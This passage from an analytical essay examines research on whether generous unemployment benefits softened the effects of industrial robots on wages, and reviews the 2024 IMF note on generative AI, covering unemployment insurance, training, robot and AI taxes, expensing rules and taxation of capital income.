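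The wage result could also come from a change in who was working. If generous benefits led the lowest-paid workers to give up looking for jobs, the average wage of those still working would rise even if nobody got a raise. Brollo replies that employment would then have fallen more in generous states, and it did not. This is a good answer because a loss of workers large enough to explain the result should be visible in the employment figures. If the people who left had earned half the average wage, about 1.6 percent of workers would have had to leave to raise the average by 0.8 percent.

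The evidence is less decisive if other people took the vacant jobs. *Unemployment Insurance Generosity and Wage Determination* (Rinz and Wasser, 2026) found that more generous benefits reduced hiring from unemployment but increased hiring of people who had been outside the labour force. The mix of people in work can therefore change without a change in total employment. The same study found that generous benefits made people less likely to leave the labour force, which counts against the version of the problem that worried Brollo.

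### Better matches or higher pay for everyone

Brollo attributes the wage result to generous benefits giving displaced workers time to find jobs that suited their skills. The paper does not measure this, because its data are commuting-zone averages, which don't show how long workers searched or whether their new jobs were a good fit.

A footnote in the paper makes the explanation harder to accept. Nearly every state capped benefits at about 26 weeks, so most of the variation in generosity came from the weekly amount. Larger payments can still give workers more time to turn down bad offers, because their savings last longer, but the study provides little evidence about the effects of longer benefits.

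Later research on individual workers found a different pattern. Ko (2024), in *Does Unemployment Insurance Attenuate the Scarring Effect?*, used a survey that ran from 1979 to 2018 to follow Americans who had lost jobs through layoffs or plant closures. In states and years that offered 13 more weeks of benefits, these workers recovered 10 to 15 percent of their lost earnings over ten years. They worked more hours, but their hourly wages hardly changed. The share of earnings that benefits replaced made little difference to hours or hourly wages. Brollo, by contrast, used variation mostly in the weekly benefit amount and found an effect on wages but none on employment.

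Ko's results do support a broader idea of better matching between workers and jobs. Workers with access to longer benefits were more likely to end up in jobs with health insurance and less likely to be dissatisfied with their jobs. But better matches of this kind would not show up in Brollo's wage data.

Rinz and Wasser did not study robots, but they provide the most useful test of whether benefits raise wages through better job matches. If they do, the gains should go mainly to people who have been unemployed. Using survey data from 2005 to 2024, Rinz and Wasser found that a 10 percent increase in benefit generosity raised the wages of people hired after a layoff by about 1.3 percent. It raised wages by almost the same amount for people who moved straight from one job to another and for people who never changed jobs.

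This suggests that much of the effect comes from how employers set pay. When unemployment is less frightening, workers can hold out for higher wages, and a firm that has to offer more to new staff may end up paying its existing staff more too. The lowest wages rose most, which fits Brollo's finding about workers without degrees. So the newer evidence makes it more plausible that generous benefits supported wages in places with many robots, but less plausible that better matching was the main reason. The effect was much weaker from 2020 to 2024, when pandemic benefits and other large stimulus programmes overlapped.

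Local spending is another possible channel, since people with larger benefits buy more from local businesses. Di Maggio and Kermani (2016), in *The Importance of Unemployment Insurance as an Automatic Stabilizer*, estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in benefit generosity reduced the effect of local economic shocks on employment growth by 7 percent and on earnings growth by 6 percent. Higher local spending should protect jobs as well as wages, so it probably does not explain much of Brollo's result, though it may matter in the first year or two after a shock. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) applies a similar idea to automation. In its theoretical model, payments aimed at displaced workers reduce the demand lost to layoffs, but a universal basic income does not.

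Researchers may now be able to test the search explanation better, because states differ more in how long they pay benefits. By July 2024 the maximum duration ranged from 12 weeks in Arkansas and Florida to 30 in Massachusetts. Congress may narrow these differences again. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reported that Senate Democrats had proposed federal minimum standards in October 2026, with benefits lasting up to 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent. Brollo's study offers some support for raising weekly payments but almost none for extending how long they last. Ko's evidence is more relevant to extending them.

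## The 2024 IMF note on generative AI and fiscal policy

A month after Brollo's robot paper came out, Brollo, Dabla-Norris and colleagues (2024) used its results in *Broadening the Gains from Generative AI*, a Staff Discussion Note on how governments should tax and spend if generative AI replaced large numbers of workers. The note lists its seven authors alphabetically, and the IMF's recommended citation shortens the list to "Brollo and Others", which makes Brollo look like the lead author. According to a footnote, Era Dabla-Norris and Ruud de Mooij led the work. The other four authors are Daniel Garcia-Macia, Tibor Hanappi, Li Liu and Anh Dinh Minh Nguyen. The IMF's blog post about the note, *Fiscal Policy Can Help Broaden the Gains of Artificial Intelligence to Humanity* (2024), lists Brollo among five colleagues who "also contributed".

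The chapter on social protection takes its evidence on past automation from Brollo's research, repeating the robot study's findings on wages and poverty. It also cites Brollo's work on safety nets in developing countries. The main text does not credit its other parts to individual authors, so Brollo's contribution to the model and the tax proposals is unknown.

### A model of rapid automation

The authors expect generative AI to spread faster than earlier technologies, so they also built a model of a large and rapid wave of automation. The model economy has two sectors. Each uses workers, ordinary capital, and automated capital that can replace workers. Unemployed people can look for work in either sector, but changing sectors means a period without a job, which may be long if their skills don't fit. While unemployed, they live entirely on benefits funded by a tax on wages.

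The authors then made automated capital much more productive in one sector. Employment there falls by 20 percent over about 15 years, while wages rise by about 15 percent because the whole economy becomes more productive. Unemployment eventually falls below its starting level because the other sector needs more workers. For example, if software makes it cheaper to design houses, people may build more of them and need more bricklayers.

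During the years in between, unemployment rises while people change sectors, and those without work cut their spending sharply. Workers who still have jobs save more in case they lose them, which weakens demand further.

These numbers describe a scenario, not a forecast. The authors based the 20 percent fall on a projection by the consultancy McKinsey that automation could replace 20 to 30 percent of working time by 2030. Some of that time would be hours saved in jobs that survive, but the authors treat all of it as lost jobs. The rise in wages is also uncertain, because only one sector in the model automates quickly. If AI replaced workers in both sectors at once, they would have fewer jobs to move to.

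### Temporary benefits, training and unconditional payments

The authors used the model to compare two ways of making unemployment insurance more generous. One is a permanent 1-percentage-point increase in the share of previous pay that benefits replace. The other raises that share only while unemployment is more than 1 point above its normal level, by 0.6 points for each point unemployment was above normal in the previous quarter. If it was 2 points above normal, for instance, benefits would replace an extra 1.2 percent of previous pay.

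Both options protect the spending of people without work. The permanent increase also weakens the incentive to look for a job long after the disruption has passed, so unemployment stays higher and the government must keep wage taxes higher to pay for it. In the model, this reduces overall welfare. The temporary increase gives the most support when jobs are hardest to find, then ends, and produces the larger gain in welfare.

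The case for temporary increases comes from the model rather than from Brollo's evidence. In the model, a disincentive counts against permanent increases. The robot study found no greater job losses in generous states, so it showed no sign of that disincentive, although the data could have missed a small effect.

Benefits help people through unemployment but do not teach them the skills another sector needs. When the authors added training to the temporary benefits in their model, unemployment rose less, wages fell less during the transition, and workers moved to the growing sector sooner. As evidence from outside the model, they cite a study of American programmes that prepared people for jobs in particular industries, such as health care, and raised their earnings by 14 to 38 percent in the following year. Other training may be less effective, especially if nobody knows which jobs AI will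 leave.

The authors did not recommend unconditional payments to everyone in 2024, since job losses were not widespread and existing programmes in most rich countries gave more protection at lower cost. They did see one advantage in universal payments, which would reach well-paid workers hurt by AI. If human work became increasingly unnecessary, they would want governments to share the gains through unconditional payments, and they suggested thinking about the design and infrastructure beforehand.

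The note sets no threshold for moving to universal payments, such as a level of unemployment or a fall in labour's share of income. In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, Kristalina Georgieva (2026), the IMF's managing director, still saw "no apparent impact on the job market" in October 2026. She also cited IMF research from Asia and the Pacific that found employers' demand had fallen by about 10 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI. On her reading of the job market, the conditions for universal payments had not yet been met.

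### From factory robots to office workers

Industrial robots mostly replaced people doing manual and routine work. Generative AI is expected to affect more highly educated workers, although the authors note that it could also make robots more capable. Generous unemployment insurance protected wages mainly among people without a college degree, so Brollo's evidence is strongest for a different group from the one most exposed to AI.

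American states cap weekly benefits, which is one reason for caution. Suppose a state replaces half of previous pay up to $500 a week. A warehouse worker who earned $800 gets $400, or 50 percent, but an accountant who earned $2,000 gets only $500, or 25 percent. The accountant probably has more savings, but the benefits give the accountant less reason to hold out for a suitable job. A higher cap would help, although Brollo did not test caps high enough to show how much.

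A wider shock could also make a longer job search less useful. A displaced car worker in 2004 could look for a job in an industry that had few robots. If AI reduces hiring in accounting, law and customer service at the same time, more weeks of searching may not lead to a better job match. Any wage gains from workers' stronger bargaining position could also disappear if employers need far fewer workers.

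The authors accept that AI may require larger changes than robots did. Among other options, they discuss wage insurance, which temporarily replaces part of the pay a displaced worker loses by taking a lower-paid job. It might suit an experienced office worker who cannot find work at their old salary and would take too long to retrain. The robot study supports the general idea that public programmes can soften the effects of automation, but provides no direct evidence on wage insurance.

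### The dispute over taxing AI

The authors advise against a special tax on generative AI, but their model supports a temporary automation tax if disruption is severe. They compared two ways to fund unemployment benefits, a tax on automated capital and a tax on wages. The automation tax slows the replacement of workers, so unemployment rises less, but it also lowers productivity and average wages. The loss outweighs the gain when workers can change sectors fairly easily, but when changing sectors is very difficult, the tax improves welfare even if the government does not want to redistribute income.

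Their objection to a tax is mostly practical. In the model, capital that replaces workers is a separate stock, but a real tax authority would have to identify it. One law firm might use an AI system to help its lawyers take on more clients, while another uses the same system to replace its paralegals. Companies could also relabel their software or move it abroad. The authors concluded that a tax would be hard to design and could slow productivity growth, including where AI makes workers more useful.

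Some economists who defend taxes on automation argue that companies ignore part of the cost of layoffs. A firm saves a worker's salary but doesn't pay for the worker's months of unemployment or the benefits that taxpayers provide. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo found that a robot tax could help by discouraging the automation that adds least to productivity. Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi found a case for taxing automation while workers adjust, but not in the long run. Others support these taxes as a way to reduce inequality. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning estimated the best tax at 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's price.

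Opponents of robot taxes start from a 1971 result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. Under their assumptions, governments should raise money without taxes that change how firms produce things, because such taxes reduce the output society gets from the same resources. Klaus Prettner and Holger Strulik argued that robot taxes are a poor way to redistribute income because they reduce growth so much. Uwe Thuemmel found that the best policy could even be a robot subsidy. If robots mainly replace middle-wage workers, taxing robots narrows the gap between those workers and the best paid, but widens the gap between them and the worst paid.

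In *Future tax policy*, Korinek (2026) proposed a compromise that treats consumer AI services differently from AI that companies use in production. For example, a tax on a household's subscription to an AI entertainment service would not change how a factory makes cars. Anton Korinek, an economist with an unpaid position on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, also argued that the main burden of taxation must move away from labour. He and his co-author suggested that, in the longer term, it may make sense to tax the resources that highly capable AI systems accumulate.

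In October 2026, a session at the IMF and World Bank annual meetings in Bangkok discussed taxes on computing power, energy and AI subscriptions, as bangkokbiznews' *IMF ถกภาษีเอไอ* (2026) reported. These would be easier to define than a tax on job-replacing software because officials would not have to decide which programs replace workers. They would also tax useful applications as heavily as harmful ones, and companies could buy computing power in another country. I think the note's practical objection is therefore weaker against a tax on computing power, but its concern about productivity still applies.

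The theoretical framework of Acemoglu and his co-authors also includes a reason to do without a special tax on automation. If a government can freely adjust its general taxes on capital and labour, raising capital taxes relative to labour taxes is enough to discourage excessive automation. This helps explain why the note concentrates on company taxes and capital income.

### Tax breaks for software

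Company taxes already affect the choice between hiring people and buying software. Economists measure this effect with the marginal effective tax rate, which reflects how much taxes raise the pre-tax return an investment needs to break even. The rate depends heavily on when a company can deduct the investment's cost.

Suppose a company pays tax at 25 percent and needs a 10 percent return after tax. It buys software for $100 that lasts a year. If it can deduct the cost only at the end of the year, the software has to bring in $113.33. The company then pays a quarter of the $13.33 profit in tax and keeps $10. If it can deduct the full cost immediately, it saves $25 in tax, so the software costs it $75. The software then has to bring in $110, of which the company keeps $82.50 after tax, or 10 percent more than $75. The tax raises the required pre-tax return from 10 to 13.3 percent in the first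 case but leaves it at 10 percent in the second.

Full expensing, which lets firms deduct the whole cost of an investment immediately, favours automation when it applies to software but not to investments that create work for people, such as offices. Brollo and her colleagues compared how different assets were taxed relative to buildings in up to 85 economies. Germany, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United States were among those that taxed purchased software and computer hardware more lightly than buildings. Most countries, especially poorer ones, taxed them more heavily. Brollo and her colleagues wanted countries with lighter taxes on software and hardware to reconsider those tax breaks, and warned countries with heavier taxes that they might be holding back useful technology.

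The categories are crude. Studies generally find that software replaces labour, but computer hardware tends to replace less skilled workers and help more skilled ones. Changing the rules for purchased software would also miss much generative AI, because companies can normally deduct monthly subscription fees as an ordinary expense, as they do wages.

The United States has moved further from the authors' advice. They expected full expensing to expire by 2026, and the share of the cost that companies could deduct immediately had already fallen to 60 percent in 2024. In July 2025, Congress made full expensing permanent for equipment and most purchased software acquired after 19 January 2025. The law also extended it to some new factory buildings for a limited period, so the bias is smaller for manufacturers. Companies must still deduct the cost of an ordinary office building over 39 years.

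*IMF research shows better tax system design can raise revenue, growth* (Lawder, 2026) reports an October 2026 IMF estimate that immediate deduction of investment costs could increase the long-run capital stock by 6.4 percent in advanced economies, provided that governments still taxed unusually high profits. This does not conflict with the 2024 note's complaint about unequal treatment, since a country could give every asset the same deduction. Although the estimate may seem to support the American approach, immediate deduction would make capital cheaper relative to workers, and Brollo and her coauthors worried in the 2024 note that low taxes on capital could cause too many layoffs. Governments therefore have to trade off more investment against slower automation.

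### Taxing capital income

Even if AI made everyone's job more productive, governments could lose revenue if a smaller share of income went to workers. In the early 1980s, advanced economies taxed labour and capital at similar average rates. By 2018, the rate on labour was almost 10 percentage points higher than the rate on capital. With that gap, a government loses about $10 in revenue for each $100 that moves from wages to profits.

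Wenger (2026), in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, calculated that taxes on labour generate two-thirds of US federal revenue. Losing a third of jobs would not necessarily cost the government a third of that money, because some of the lost wages would become taxable profits. At the Bangkok session, Adrian Brown of the Windfall Trust, which studies how to share AI's economic gains, presented a scenario in which AI displaces about 30 percent of workers in rich countries over ten years. Government revenue falls by 3 to 4 percent, or by about 8 percent if profits also move abroad. bangkokbiznews reported that the total strain on budgets could reach double digits once higher welfare spending is included.

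Capital income is also much more concentrated than wages. In the European countries that Brollo and colleagues examined, the top 10 percent of wage earners received 20 to 30 percent of all wages, while the top 10 percent of capital income recipients received 60 to 95 percent of all capital income. The authors therefore recommended stronger corporate taxes, helped by the global minimum tax, and more exchange of information between countries to catch evasion. They also recommended taxing capital gains more effectively. In the United States, for instance, heirs owe no income tax on gains that built up before the owner's death.

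The authors also proposed an additional tax on excess profits, which they said need not single out AI companies. The Irish Examiner's headline, *Balance effects of AI with profits tax and green levy, says IMF*, attributed this proposal and a levy on AI's carbon emissions to the IMF rather than to the authors. Taxing AI profits has since gained support from outside the IMF. Saadoun (2026), in *Taxing Tech in Age of AI Could Fund Human Rights*, argued that the money could help governments deal with the effects of AI, and pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI had both floated tax increases on companies that benefit from AI.

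### Countries with small budgets and large informal sectors

Much of this advice assumes the government knows who has lost a job and can afford to help. Almost half of unemployed workers in advanced economies receive unemployment benefits, but very few do in most developing economies, partly because many people there work informally, without a contract or contributions. A temporary increase in unemployment insurance would not reach a street vendor whose customers have lost their jobs.

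For these countries, the authors emphasized social assistance more, along with digital systems that identify poor households and pay them quickly. They also ran the model with slower automation that affects fewer jobs. In this version, a government that responded strongly and introduced training after two and a half years limited unemployment much better than one that did less and waited five years. The result shows the value of money and capable officials, but it doesn't explain how a country without them can get them. Pakistan, where Brollo and two colleagues had estimated a spending gap of 16 percent of GDP for basic development goals, would have many other needs competing for any new revenue.

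The tax advice also needs adapting for developing countries. They generally tax capital income more than labour income already, so they have no gap like the American one to close, although their rates on both are low. The model's tax on wages would fall mainly on the minority of workers in formal jobs. If local companies replace workers with AI from abroad, part of the money that used to pay local wages goes to foreign firms that the government may be unable to tax.

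Poorer countries may see less disruption at first because fewer of their people do office work. People there also have less savings, so each dollar of support may help them more. I think the note's advice on payment systems and household registers is the most useful for these countries, because those systems would help in a drought or recession even if AI takes few jobs.

### The IMF's position in 2026

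Georgieva's public warnings became stronger in 2026, although her tax advice stayed close to the note. On 12 October she called AI a "slow-moving tsunami" and warned that it could tilt the economy from labour toward capital, according to The Irish Times' *‘A slow-moving tsunami’* (2026). Three days later, she wrote that tax systems should not "excessively favor or impede automation". She also recommended unemployment insurance and retraining, and asked governments to review their budget plans because AI could erode the tax base while debt was already high. Her statement is a better guide to the institution's position than a Staff Discussion Note, but she did not specify how much encouragement or discouragement is excessive.

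In December 2025 the IMF also brought together about 50 experts, including people from Google DeepMind and the US Federal Reserve, to work through more disruptive scenarios. InternetUA's *МВФ назвав несподівану загрозу штучного інтелекту для економіки* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, described their concern that governments could lose the income tax paid by office workers just as more people needed support. Options for replacing that revenue included taxes on AI use or computing power and higher taxes on wealth and consumption. The IMF did not adopt these options as recommendations.

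The IMF published a summary of the exercise in April 2026. Two of the 2024 note's seven authors were involved, Dabla-Norris in guiding the work and Nguyen as a co-author. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) does not list Brollo as an author.

In November, Mann (2026) reported in *IMF Wants Tax Systems Ready for AI Age* that the IMF proposed no AI tax but wanted tax systems to adapt as AI reduced taxable income. This matches the 2024 advice, but the IMF document behind the report has not been identified, so it is unclear who wrote it and whether it states the IMF's official position or only the views of its staff. No public statement by Brollo on AI after the 2024 note has been found, though one may exist.
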